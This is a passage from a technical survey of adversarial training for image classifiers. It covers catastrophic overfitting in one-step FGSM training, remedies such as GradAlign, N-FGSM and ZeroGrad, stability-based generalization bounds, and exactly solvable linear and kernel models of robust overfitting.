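GradAlign prevented collapse on CIFAR-10 even at a budget of 32/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran that test only as a check, since clean accuracy was 23%. At 16/255, GradAlign gave 28.88% robust accuracy, while FGSM training with or without a random start ended at zero and ten-step PGD training reached 33.24%. Some GradAlign runs still collapsed at this budget when λ was too small. To check that the networks did not resist only PGD, Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tested them with AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks. Under AutoAttack at 8/255,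 the GradAlign network kept 44.5% accuracy, compared with 42.8% for the network trained using FGSM with a random start.

This is better evidence than the simultaneous drops in the training curves, because the experimenters controlled alignment and the collapse did not happen. The penalty might restrict the network in other ways, so the result does not prove that lost alignment is the only cause. It does separate catastrophic overfitting from robust overfitting, since FGSM training with GradAlign ran for 200 epochs without collapsing, but longer training still slightly lowered robust accuracy on test images while slightly raising clean accuracy, as in robust overfitting.

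### Where the bend appears

*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2021) attributes catastrophic overfitting to one-step training's use of only maximum-size perturbations. It calls the result decision boundary distortion, in which the network classifies an image correctly after the full perturbation but wrongly after a smaller one in the same direction. The loss along that direction rises and then falls, like the curve 4t(1 − t) between t = 0 and t = 1. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) shows the same distortion in another FGSM-trained network.

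Kim and colleagues try several fractions of the perturbation and train on the smallest one that causes a mistake. This would expose the peak at t = 1/2, but the resulting models are much less robust. *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) compares one-step methods and reports that this one reached 33.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where FGSM with a random start reached 46.1%, and only 1.9% at 16/255. The diagnosis also conflicts with the corner experiment described above, in which PGD training used only full-size perturbations and did not collapse, so maximum size can do harm only in combination with a poor choice of direction.

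Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli examined the distortion more closely. After collapse, accuracy was lowest at about 20% of the FGSM perturbation and rose again beyond it, because a new decision boundary had formed along the attack direction. They then reran the epochs around a collapse and tested the network batch by batch, with 196 batches to an epoch:

| Batches | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy along the FGSM direction |
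|---|---|---|
| 0 to 140 | Robust | Lower for larger perturbations, as in a healthy network |
| 140 to 392 | Falls to zero | Rises to almost the same level at 20%, 60% and 100% of the full perturbation |
| 392 to 784 | Stays at zero | Falls at 20% of the full perturbation, as the new boundary forms |

The network lost its robustness before the new boundary appeared. In the middle stage, no perturbation along the FGSM direction was an effective attack, whatever its size, so PGD must have been succeeding in other directions. The curve 4t(1 − t) describes the network after the collapse, and the distortion that Kim and colleagues identified looks like a consequence of the collapse. Falling gradient alignment fits the middle stage better, because it means the gradient at the original image no longer points toward the directions in which attacks succeed. However, this detailed record covers only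 one run.

The one-step DeepFool attack gives a further reason to doubt that a bend along the attack direction is essential to catastrophic overfitting. DeepFool estimates the distance to the decision boundary and sets the length of its perturbation accordingly. In Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's run, training with it collapsed gradually, from about epoch 36 to epoch 65, because the perturbations became too short to be effective. No new boundary formed along the attack direction, and larger perturbations remained more effective than smaller ones.

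### More noise and longer perturbations

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also tested the idea that shorter perturbations prevent collapse. They computed a perturbation with a random start and scaled it up to the length of a plain FGSM perturbation. At 8/255, training with step sizes up to 0.75ε did not collapse, but plain FGSM did with perturbations of exactly the same length, so the direction must matter too. In a second experiment, they kept the random start but left out the clipping. This made the perturbations longer, but it also raised the best robust accuracy from 43.6% to 47.6% and the largest workable budget from 8/255 to 11/255.

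De Jorge and colleagues took this further with N-FGSM, which treats the noise as a change to the training image and then attacks the noisy image:

δ = η + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y))

N-FGSM draws each entry of the noise η uniformly from [−k, k] and clips nothing. By default, k = 2ε and α = ε. If we treat the noise and the sign of the gradient as independent, as in the earlier lemma, the average squared length of the perturbation is d(k²/3 + α²) = (7/3)dε². A typical perturbation is therefore about 1.53ε√d long, or about 1.5 times as long as one from plain FGSM. If long perturbations caused collapse, N-FGSM should collapse first.

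The table compares the methods, with lengths in units of ε√d. The third column gives the distance from the point where the attack computes its gradient, under the same independence assumption. De Jorge and colleagues measured the accuracies on CIFAR-10 under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

| Training method | Length from the original image | Length from the gradient point | 8/255 | 10/255 | 16/255 |
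|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM, random start, α = 1.25ε | 0.89 | 0.95 | 46.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 1.00 | 1.00 | 48.1% | 40.8% | 26.6% |
| N-FGSM | 1.53 | 1.00 | 48.1% | 41.6% | 27.7% |
| Ten-step PGD | varies | varies | 51.3% | 45.0% | 32.2% |

N-FGSM was as robust as GradAlign with about a third of the computation. The third column gives the perturbation's length from the point where the attack computes the gradient, because a linear approximation is most accurate near that point. After a random start, that point is no longer the original image. By this measure, the random start shortens the perturbation by only 5%, and N-FGSM's step is exactly as long as plain FGSM's. Perturbation length therefore does not explain which methods collapse, whether it is measured from the original image or from the point where the gradient is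 computed.

N-FGSM needs its noise to prevent collapse. Longer perturbations do not explain its protection, since plain FGSM also collapsed at larger step sizes. The noise also has to grow with the step size. With the noise magnitude fixed at k = ε, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.7% robust accuracy and a step of 1.5ε gave zero. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli had already noticed that the noise enters the formula twice, because it sets both the point where the attack computes the gradient and the point where the step starts. Training failed when they removed the noise from either place.

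These results contradict the claim that a random start works by shortening the perturbation, but not the wider account based on local linearity. De Jorge and colleagues plotted the loss around a test image at the end of training and found it close to linear for N-FGSM and GradAlign, but badly distorted for the two methods that had collapsed. They suggested that strong noise smooths the loss without an explicit penalty. This is plausible because older theory links training on noisy inputs to a smoothness penalty, but they did not prove it for noise combined with an attack.

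On ImageNet, the evidence about random starts is contradictory. At 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion got 20.6% robust accuracy from plain FGSM, while training with a random start collapsed after about three epochs. De Jorge and colleagues saw the opposite, with plain FGSM collapsing and the random start reaching 16.5%. The two groups prepared their images differently, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion had not repeated their runs because of the compute required. Near the perturbation size where collapse begins, chance or small differences in training may determine whether a run collapses.

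### What makes training bend the loss

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's two lemmas concern the length of a perturbation and a network with random weights, so neither describes training. They observed the change from a nearly linear network to a badly curved one but did not derive it. In *ZeroGrad*, Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021) tried to explain this change, particularly why it is so abrupt.

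They argue that because the sign function jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, a tiny change in the weights can flip the sign of a near-zero gradient and move the corresponding pixel value from one edge of the box to the other. Robustly trained networks tend to have many near-zero gradients late in training, which would explain why collapse does not happen at the start.

To formalize this, Golgooni and colleagues treated the attacked image as a function of the weights and differentiated the training loss. One term of the result contains the derivative of the sign function, which is zero everywhere except for an infinite spike at zero. They assumed that for some training image and some pixel value, the gradient is exactly zero at the original image, is not zero at the attacked image, and changes with the weights. That term is then infinite. At a minimum of the loss, the remaining term, which drives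 the weight update, would have to cancel it, so they concluded that the weights may undergo a huge update as the network approaches a minimum.

This heuristic argument has a serious gap. FGSM training holds the attacked images fixed during the weight update, so it never computes the infinite term, and nothing pushes the weights toward values where the two terms cancel. An attack that flips easily could still disrupt training, but the equations do not show that it causes a collapse.

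The experiments are more persuasive. Golgooni and colleagues saw an unusually large change in the weights in the epoch of the collapse, along with a jump in the perturbations from one epoch to the next. The jump disappeared when they set the smallest 35% of each image's gradient entries to zero before taking the sign. This method, ZeroGrad, reached 47.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, matching GradAlign with almost no extra computation.

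However, zeroing those entries also shortens the perturbation, because the corresponding pixels stay at their random starting values. With the settings used at 8/255, its length is about 0.88ε√d, almost the same as for FGSM with a random start. Success at this budget therefore does not show that tiny gradients were the problem.

A variant called MultiGrad computes the gradient at three random points in the box and keeps only the entries whose signs agree. This discards the parts of the attack that depend on where in the box the gradient was taken. MultiGrad reached 47.9% robust accuracy at 8/255. Both methods did worse at larger budgets. In the comparison by de Jorge and colleagues, ZeroGrad did not collapse but had only 13.1% robust accuracy at 16/255, and some MultiGrad runs on CIFAR-10 collapsed at budgets of 14/255 and above.

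Some training images seem to contribute more to collapse than others. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) divided the CIFAR-10 training images into groups by the length of their gradients and trained a network on each group. As the step size increased, the networks trained on the images with the longest gradients collapsed first. This is compatible with ZeroGrad, since a long gradient can still have many entries close to zero.

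*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* proposes a feedback loop. Training on the few images whose loss falls under attack distorts the network further, which creates more such images, and within a few batches the distortion is severe. This loop would explain why catastrophic overfitting is sudden, and it fits the example above, in which bending the line lowers the training loss as effectively as flattening it. But it only describes what happens in training runs, and a theory would have to derive the loop from the FGSM training rule and predict the budget at which it starts.

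The structure of the data may also matter. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues, 2022) showed that modifying the training images can trigger collapse. This result led to later explanations of catastrophic overfitting as a learned shortcut.

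## 2021–2022: generalization bounds that grow with training time

Before 2020, theorists had proved that robust learning can need more data than ordinary learning and had derived bounds on the robust generalization gap. Those results did not account for training time, so they could not explain why robustness on new data peaks and then declines during training. In 2021 and 2022, two groups used algorithmic stability to derive bounds that depend explicitly on the number of training steps.

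### What theory offered before 2020

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a simple model of the data. The label y is +1 or −1, and the input is

x = yμ + σg

where μ is a fixed list of d numbers with Euclidean length √d, g is a list of d independent standard Gaussian numbers, and σ sets the amount of noise. If every entry of μ is +1 or −1, each input value carries a signal of size 1 and noise of size σ. The noise can be as large as c·d^¼ for some small constant c, so when d is large it swamps the signal in any single value. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) give the result: one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but a classifier that is robust to ℓ∞ attacks needs about √d examples. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, √d is about 55.

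A rough calculation shows where √d comes from. The classifier's weights w are the average of yᵢxᵢ over the training examples. With one example, w is μ plus noise. On a new input, the signal adds about d to the margin and the noise adds a random amount of about c²d, so the prediction is usually right if c is small. An attacker can lower the margin by ε‖w‖₁, which is about εσd because the entries of w are roughly of size σ. This exceeds d once σ is larger than 1/ε. Averaging n examples cuts the noise in each entry to σ/√n, so reducing it to a constant size takes about σ² = c²√d examples.

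Schmidt and colleagues proved that the difference in sample size holds for any learning algorithm and any type of model, and they found a similar difference in experiments on image datasets. But the theorem only compares numbers of examples. The averaging rule has no training steps, so its robustness can't start to fall during training.

Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, bounded the generalization gap. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can fit noise. To compute it, one attaches a random sign to each training example, finds the function whose values best match the signs, and averages how well they match over all choices of signs. With high probability, the generalization gap is at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses, plus a term that shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of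 training examples.

For linear classifiers whose weights have Euclidean length at most W, an attack can lower the margin by up to εW√d, which increases the complexity of the margins by at most εW√d/(2√n). Limiting ‖w‖₁ instead removes the factor √d. The bound covers every classifier in the class at once, so it is the same before and after training.

### Stability and the generalization gap

Stability analysis starts from a different question: how far do the final weights move if someone replaces one training example and trains again?

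We can bound the generalization gap by bounding how much the weights change when we replace one training example, z, with a fresh one and retrain. The new network was not trained on z, so its loss on z is, on average, a test loss. The original network's loss on z is a training loss, so the gap is the average change in the loss on z when we replace it. If the replacement moves the weights by at most Δ, and the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance in the weights, the gap is at most LΔ.

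Hardt, Recht and Singer bounded Δ for ordinary training in 2016. Their argument compares two copies of a network that start from the same weights and train on datasets differing in one example, with one example per step. In most steps, both copies use the same example. Such a step never increases the distance between the copies if the loss is convex in the weights, its gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, and the learning rate τ is at most 1/β. The distance can grow only when the step uses the example that differs, which happens with probability 1/n, and then by at most 2τL. After T steps the expected distance is at most 2LτT/n, and the gap is at most 2L²τT/n.

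### Why the attack breaks the argument

The argument requires a gradient that changes gradually with the weights, but taking the maximum over perturbations can make the gradient jump even if the ordinary loss is smooth.

Suppose a model with one weight θ predicts θx, with squared loss (θx − 1)² and input x = 1. Without an attack, the slope of the loss at θ = 0 is −2. If an attacker can move x by up to ε, the worst input depends on the sign of θ. When θ is slightly positive, the worst input is 1 − ε and the slope is close to −2 + 2ε. When θ is slightly negative, the worst input is 1 + ε and the slope is close to −2 − 2ε. The slope therefore jumps by 4ε at zero, so two copies of the model on either side of zero can move apart even when they train on the same example.

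Xing, Song and Cheng (2021), in *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training*, applied an existing bound for non-smooth losses, which Bassily and colleagues had published in 2020. For convex losses and a constant learning rate, the distance between the two copies is then at most of order

Lτ√T + LτT/n

The first term does not contain n, so more data does not reduce it. Xing and colleagues also showed that this instability can occur by constructing a smooth ordinary loss for which adversarial training reaches a distance of order τ√T + τT/n once T is at least n.

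They identified two sources of the jumps. The first is that some weights, such as θ = 0 above, cause jumps whatever the data. The second is that when the network fits its training data almost perfectly, the gradient with respect to the input is close to zero, so the attack has no clear direction and can switch easily. This would make training less stable in its later stages, when robust overfitting occurs, but the bound does not include this effect.

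In this theory, a low learning rate and very long training can make both the gap and the training error small. Xing and colleagues suggested T = n² steps at a learning rate of τ = n^(−3/2), but called this impractical. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, it would mean 50,000 passes through the data at a learning rate of about 0.00000009. They instead proposed adding random noise to the weights and inputs so that training rarely lands on a jump, and proved that this improves stability for linear and logistic regression.

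### A bound that depends on ε

The bound from Xing and colleagues does not depend on the perturbation budget ε. When ε is tiny, adversarial training is almost the same as ordinary training, so the extra term it adds to the bound should vanish as ε approaches zero. Xiao and colleagues derived a bound with this property.

They assumed that the ordinary loss is smooth, so that its gradient with respect to the weights changes by at most β per unit of distance in the weights and by at most L_z per unit of distance in the input. For two sets of weights θ₁ and θ₂, the attacker may choose different worst-case inputs, but both lie within ε of the original and so within 2ε of each other. If h is the loss under attack, then

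‖∇h(θ₁) − ∇h(θ₂)‖ ≤ β‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + η, with η = 2L_zε

Xiao and colleagues call this η-approximate smoothness. The gradient can jump by at most η, a single number unrelated to the random start in FGSM. In the one-weight example, L_z is 2 at θ = 0, so η = 4ε, which is exactly the size of the jump.

The rest follows Hardt and colleagues. When the two copies use the same example, a step can now move them apart by up to τη. When they use different examples, the step can separate them by up to 2τL. Since the second case has probability 1/n, the expected distance grows by at most τ(η + 2L/n) per step. Adding up T steps and multiplying by L gives

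generalization gap ≤ L(η + 2L/n)τT = 2L·L_z·ε·τT + 2L²τT/n

The first term grows with the perturbation budget and the number of training steps, and does not shrink with more data. The second term is the one from ordinary training.

| Analysis | Upper limit on the distance, up to constants | Part that does not shrink with n |
|---|---|---|
| Hardt and colleagues, ordinary training | LτT/n | none |
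| Xing and colleagues | Lτ√T + LτT/n | Lτ√T |
| Xiao and colleagues | ητT + LτT/n | ητT |

To get a curve that falls and then rises, Xiao and colleagues added a standard bound on the optimization error, the amount by which the training loss exceeds its minimum. If D is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones, the total excess loss on new data is at most

LητT + 2L²τT/n + D²/(τT) + L²τ

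The third term falls during training while the first two rise. The sum is smallest at T* = D/(τ√(Lη + 2L²/n)), which gives a theoretical reason for early stopping. When n is large, quadrupling ε halves T* and roughly doubles the lowest value of the bound. Averaging the weights over all of training, another common remedy, halves the first two terms.

The growth disappears if the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upward by at least some amount γ in every direction. The gap is then at most Lη/γ + 2L²/(γn) however long training lasts. An ℓ2 penalty on the weights makes a convex loss strongly convex, so a strong enough penalty should prevent robust overfitting, as it did in the experiments by Rice and colleagues.

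### How well the bound fits real training

Xiao and colleagues' main experiments used PGD training at a fixed learning rate, as in the theory, with budgets from 2/255 to 10/255. The decline was faster at larger budgets, which agrees with the bound. They also noticed that the decline looked close to linear in T at small budgets and closer to √T at large ones, but did not explain why.

The two upper bounds suggest a reason. Both apply to convex losses, so the smaller one sets the limit. That is the linear bound until about T = (L/η)², and the square-root bound after that. Since η is proportional to ε, the switch comes sooner when ε is larger. The match is encouraging but loose, because Xiao and colleagues reported no fitted exponents and both formulas are only upper limits.

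When the learning rate varies, as it does in the usual schedule, the sum of the learning rates over all steps replaces τT in the bound. Xiao and colleagues also trained with the 200-epoch schedule that Rice and colleagues had used. Its three stages contribute to the sum in proportion to 10 (100 epochs at a rate of 0.1), 0.5 and 0.05, so about 95% of the bound's growth comes in the first 100 epochs. Robust test accuracy began to fall at around epoch 100, when the bound had almost stopped growing. The growing term therefore cannot explain when the decline starts, although this does not contradict the bound, since the true gap may be far below it.

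The bound also does not explain why robust overfitting usually leaves clean accuracy intact. The proof bounds how far the weights move, and the constant L applies to the loss on clean images as well as on attacked ones, so the same bound holds for both generalization gaps.

For a fixed number of epochs, the bound also gets worse as the dataset grows. One epoch takes a number of steps proportional to n, so the term from ordinary training stays constant while the term with ε increases in proportion to n. But extra data helped in the experiments by Rice and colleagues. Even for ordinary training, the bound rises with every epoch while test loss usually keeps improving, so a rising bound is evidently a poor guide to whether test performance will get worse.

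Xiao and colleagues summarized their result as a fall in robust test accuracy at a rate between ε√T and εT. The lower end comes from a theorem about the distance between weights, which does not by itself imply a fall in accuracy, because networks with distant weights can make the same predictions. The proof also uses a specially built loss. In one dataset, every example has the loss η·max(0, θ₁ − v, …, θ_T − v), with v a small constant, and training never moves the weights from zero. In the other, one example pushes all T weights up slightly. Each later step then pushes a different weight down by τη, and because these T moves are at right angles, they add up to a distance of τη√T. This construction shows that the instability is possible with approximately smooth losses, but not that image classifiers have it.

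The assumptions also fit deep networks poorly. The main theorem requires the loss to be convex in the weights, but a deep network's loss is not. A second theorem drops convexity but requires the learning rate to shrink like 1/t, where t is the step number, so it does not cover the fixed-rate experiments. Its bound contains a term LηT/β, which makes the bound uninformative once it exceeds the largest possible loss. The number of steps this takes depends on L, L_z and β, which Xiao and colleagues did not measure in their networks. ReLU networks are also not smooth in the required sense.

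### Later work on stability

*Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) later made the bounds depend on the data distribution. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues responded to the instability by changing the training algorithm to make it uniformly stable.

Tian and Mao (2025), in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, objected that the earlier bounds do not go to zero as the dataset grows. Their own analysis uses the expansiveness q of an attack, which is roughly how far the attacked image can move when the weights change a little. Without assuming convexity, they limit the distance between the two copies to

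(2L/(nβ)) · Σ (2 + qΓ/β)ᵗ, summed over t from 0 to T

where Γ plays the role of L_z. This does shrink as n grows, but every term in the sum is at least 2ᵗ. After 100 steps the sum exceeds 10³⁰, so no realistic dataset makes the bound useful. When the evaluation uses standard PGD, their bound on the gap no longer goes to zero with n either.

Tian and Mao blame the jump in PGD's sign function, which Golgooni and colleagues had already linked to catastrophic overfitting. Tian and Mao tested this by replacing sign(x) with the smooth function tanh(γx) in training on CIFAR-10. Test error rose after the first cut in the learning rate when γ was 100,000, which makes tanh(γx) almost the sign function, but not when γ was 10.

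However, the smoother attack is also weaker. For a gradient entry of 0.001, the sign function gives a full step, while tanh(10 × 0.001) gives about a hundredth of a step. The networks trained with small γ remained vulnerable to standard PGD even on their own training images. Weakening the attack by reducing the perturbation budget also reduces robust overfitting, so the experiment does not show that the jumps in the sign function cause it. Tian and Mao acknowledge that an upper bound may not adequately explain poor generalization, though they think theirs may explain robust overfitting well.

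In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reused η-approximate smoothness to compare training methods. Across 229 networks, they found larger generalization gaps after adversarial training than after methods designed for robustness to random perturbations. This result supports the link between worst-case attacks and the gap, but not the particular formula. Their version of η is 4βε + 2L, where β limits how fast the gradient changes with the input. This η stays positive at ε = 0, so their bound includes the extra growing term even without an attack.

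### Lower bounds and the law of robustness

A lower bound on robust test error that rose during training would be much better evidence. The nearest results come from work on the law of robustness, which relates a network's size to how smoothly it can fit its training data. Bubeck and Sellke proved that, for a broad class of data distributions, fitting n noisy labels on d-dimensional inputs with a function whose output changes slowly with its input requires on the order of nd parameters, far more than fitting the labels alone. Wu and colleagues later showed for general data that the function's Lipschitz constant, its steepest rate of change, must be at least of order n^(1/d). This is a weak requirement for images. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images with 3,072 input values each, n^(1/d) is only 1.0035.

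More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connected this law to robust generalization. For squared loss and an attacker who can move the input by a Euclidean distance of up to ρ, they proved that

robust generalization gap ≥ σ² − (√R + Λρ)²

σ² is now the variance of the labels that no predictor can remove, and R is the clean training error. The proof uses two bounds. The robust training error is at most (√R + Λρ)² because an attack can change the output by at most Λρ, and the error on new data is at least σ².

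Suppose σ² = 0.25 and Λρ = 0.05. If training reduces R from 0.16 to 0.01, the guaranteed gap rises from about 0.05 to 0.23. All the increase comes from the falling training error. The lower bound on test error stays at 0.25, so the theorem is compatible with a robust test error that never rises.

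## 2021–2026: models that can be solved exactly

A bound limits the robust error without giving its value, so since 2021 several groups have studied models simple enough that the error can be calculated exactly. In a linear model, the worst attack has a formula, and when the input dimension and the number of training examples grow in proportion, the trained model's error converges to a value that can be calculated. Kernel and random-feature models are closer to neural networks because they are linear in their trained weights but not in their inputs. However, none of these models learns features, and most of the results describe only the finished model, not how it changes during training.

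### The robust loss of a linear model

Suppose a model predicts w·x and has the squared loss (y − w·x)². As with the linear classifier attacked by FGSM, an ℓ∞ attack can move the prediction by up to ε‖w‖₁. In general the limit is ε‖w‖\*, where ‖w‖\* is the norm dual to the attack's, meaning the largest value of w·δ when δ has size 1. For an ℓ2 attack, it is the Euclidean length ‖w‖₂. The attacker pushes the prediction away from y, so the worst loss is

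(|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖\*)²

Training can reduce the first term while increasing the second. Suppose each input has 1,001 entries. The first is +1 or −1, and the label equals this entry plus noise of +0.1 or −0.1. One of the other 1,000 entries, chosen at random independently of the label, is 0.1, and the rest are 0. There are ten training examples, and the 0.1 is in a different position in each.

The weights (1, 0, …, 0) leave an error of 0.1 on every training example. Training can remove these errors by setting the weight on each example's own nonzero entry to +1 or −1. The table shows average squared errors, with an ℓ∞ attack of ε = 0.05.

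| | First weight only | Every training error fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error, training data | 0.0100 | 0 |
| ‖w‖₁ | 1 | 11 |
| Clean error, new data | 0.0100 | 0.0101 |
| Robust error, new data | 0.0225 | 0.42 |

Clean error barely changes because only 1% of new inputs have their nonzero entry in one of the ten positions that now have a nonzero weight. But an attacker can change all ten entries at once, so robust error rises almost twentyfold.

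Gradient descent also produces these two sets of weights in order. It learns the first weight about a thousand times faster than the others, because the first entry is large and appears in every example. Robust error therefore falls early in training and rises much later. This happens in ordinary training, but adversarial training with the same loss would not fit these errors. Increasing one of the ten weights from zero by a small amount h would reduce the error on one example by 0.1h but add 0.05h to the attack term for each of the ten examples.

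### Harmful interpolation

*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) gives a general version of the example for linear regression. Even when the smallest weights that interpolate the training data (fit it exactly) have almost no clean error, they have a large robust error if the labels are noisy, again because they fit the noise.

Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, proved a result for every method that fits noisy labels closely, whatever the model or training rule. If a function passes through a noisy label, an attacker who can move an input to that training point can make the function output that label. The extra robust error depends on how many training points the attacker can reach. For n points spread over a d-dimensional cube and an attack of radius r, that number is of order nr^d.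 While nr^d is small, the extra error is of the same order. Once nr^d reaches about 1, the robust error no longer shrinks to zero as n grows. More data can even increase the robust error, because it puts more noisy points within reach.

In one simulation with 80 examples and one input variable, a standard smoothing method had a clean error of 0.072. Peng and Yang altered the fitted function only at the training points, so that it came within 0.3 of every label. The clean error was still 0.072, but under an attack of radius 0.05 the altered function had an error of 0.489, compared with 0.158 for the original.

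This mechanism probably does not operate on images. If CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, each with 3,072 input values, were spread evenly, the expected number of training points within reach of a budget of 8/255 would be practically zero. Real images are not spread evenly, but the theorem assumes a nearly even spread.

Noise is not essential either, as Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, showed. Their inputs are standard Gaussian, and the label is exactly w₀·x, where w₀ has length 1. They fit w by ridge regression, which minimizes the average squared error plus a penalty λ‖w‖₂². As λ approaches zero, this gives the shortest w that fits the data exactly. The ℓ2 attacker may move inputs only at right angles to w₀, so the true label never changes. As n and d grow with d/n fixed, the robust error approaches

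R + ε²P + ε√(8PR/π)

where R is the clean error and P is the squared length of the part of w at right angles to w₀. This is the average of the robust loss above when the prediction error is Gaussian.

A ridge penalty shrinks w, which worsens the fit along w₀ but reduces P. For clean error, the best choice is no penalty. The attacker exploits only P, so for robust error some penalty always helps. Working out the formulas for twice as many inputs as examples gives:

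| | Exact fit | Ridge, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error along w₀ | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| P | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Clean error | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Robust error, ε = 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Robust error, ε = 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Robust error, ε = 0.6 | 0.93 | 0.88 |

The exact fit has lower clean error than the ridge solution, but higher robust error at the two larger budgets. At ε = 0.2, λ = 0.3 is too strong a penalty, though a weaker one would still help. Early stopping acts much like a ridge penalty in linear regression, so the table resembles robust overfitting, including its dependence on ε. However, the differences are small, and the model is trained without attacks. Donhauser and colleagues omitted them because ordinary ℓ2 adversarial training prevents a regression model from fitting its data exactly.

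Classification is different because the model only has to get the sign right, so adversarial training can fit every attacked training example. Donhauser and colleagues studied logistic regression with ℓ∞ attacks and labels that depend on a single input. In a simulation with 1,000 examples and 8,000 inputs, robust error on new data was clearly lower partway through gradient descent than at the end. Their theorem predicts that a suitable ridge penalty gives a lower robust error than training fully without one. They left a proof for early stopping to future work.

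They suggest that the fully trained classifier does worse because it maximizes the smallest margin on the training set. To give every example a large margin, it must spread its weight over many irrelevant inputs, which raises ‖w‖₁ relative to ‖w‖₂ and helps an ℓ∞ attacker. A penalized classifier comes closer to maximizing the average margin and keeps its weight on fewer inputs. Consistent with this, flipping some training labels made a positive margin on every example impossible, and this made the unpenalized classifier more robust, though a well-chosen penalty still worked better.

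This is one of the closest matches to robust overfitting in a solvable model, since it includes adversarial training and tracks error over time. But clean error also rose late in training, whereas in most of Rice and colleagues' experiments it held steady or fell.

### Double descent under attack

A model can sometimes fit its training data exactly without large weights. Consider a linear model with N trained weights and n examples. If N is below n, the model usually cannot fit noisy data exactly. At N = n, there is typically only one exact fit, and its weights may be enormous. When N exceeds n, there are many exact fits, and gradient descent started from zero finds the one with the smallest weights. As N grows, error on new data can therefore fall, rise to a peak near N = n, and then fall again. Rice and colleagues saw this pattern, called double descent, when they varied the width of a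 network.

*The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (Hassani and Javanmard, 2022) analyzed random-feature regression trained against ℓ2 attacks. The model is a two-layer network with a fixed random first layer, so training changes only its N output weights. The labels are a linear function of Gaussian inputs plus noise. As N, the number of training examples n and the input dimension d grow in fixed proportion, the model behaves like a linear one with matching correlations, which gives a formula for its robust error. Results from gradient descent with d = 100 and n = 300 agreed closely with the formula.

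When the attack size ε is close to zero, the formula gives the usual double descent, in which error peaks at N = n and is lowest in the limit of infinitely many weights. As ε grows, the peak moves to larger N. With three examples per input, no label noise and ε up to 0.5, robust error is lowest at a finite N above n and then rises as the model gets larger. When ε is 1 or more, trained models of every size do worse than one that always predicts zero. An attack this large can change even the true function's output by as much as its typical value.

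These curves compare finished models of different sizes, so they do not describe robust overfitting, which develops during training. The finding that extra weights hurt robustness at moderate ε conflicts with experiments by Rice and colleagues, in which doubling the usual width made networks more robust. Those networks learned their features, which could explain the difference.

### When the attacks in training do the harm

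Attacks during training can make a model less robust. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) analyzes data in which the label depends on one input, which equals +r/2 or −r/2. The other d − 1 inputs are standard Gaussian noise, and there are fewer examples than noise inputs. The attack changes only the informative input. Clarysse and colleagues call attacks "directed" when they use their budget to remove information about the class.

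Training on these attacks is equivalent to training on examples whose informative input is only r/2 − ε_train in size. The classifier responds by relying more on the noise inputs, which can also separate the few training examples. Its robust error is approximately

Φ(−(r/2 − ε_train)(r/2 − ε_test) / √(d/n))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With r = 12, d = 1,000, n = 50 and a test budget of 4.5, this comes to about 2% after ordinary training and 31% after training with the same budget as the test.

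Clarysse and colleagues saw the same effect in small image datasets when the attack blurred or darkened a bird, or covered part of an image with a black square. When the attack changed the lighting in the bird images, adversarial training did worse than ordinary training with fewer than about 200 examples and better with more. Early stopping did not remove the harm, so this is a different problem from robust overfitting. The theorem does not cover the usual ℓ∞ attack, which spreads small changes over the whole image.

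Zhang and Li (2023), in *Understanding Overfitting in Adversarial Training via Kernel Regression*, found another way for training attacks to do harm. Kernel regression predicts from a new input's similarity to the training inputs, and one such similarity function, the neural tangent kernel, describes very wide networks. Zhang and Li let the ℓ2 budget ε and the ridge penalty λ go to zero together and found that the outcome depends on λ/ε²:

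- If λ is much smaller than ε², the function has to match each label and also be flat at each training point, so that small attacks do not change it.
- If λ is much larger than ε², the result is close to ordinary kernel regression.
- If λ is of the same order as ε², the function can be smoother and more accurate than either extreme.

A function that is flat at the training points has to be steeper between them. If two training points at t = 0 and t = 1 have labels 0 and 1, the straight line through them has slope 1. The lowest-degree polynomial that fits both points and is flat at each is 3t² − 2t³, whose slope reaches 1.5 halfway. Adversarial training has made the function more robust at the training points but more fragile between them, which is a plausible reason for training and test robustness to diverge.

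Zhang and Li proved results about clean error and the steepest slope, though, not robust error. In their two-point example, both get worse without enough regularization, but worse clean error is again not typical of robust overfitting. Their MNIST tests used random noise instead of attacks and gave weak support. For 2s against 7s, the clean error with the smallest penalty was 0.1615, close to the best value of 0.1603 and well below the 0.2149 of ordinary kernel regression.

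### Benign overfitting

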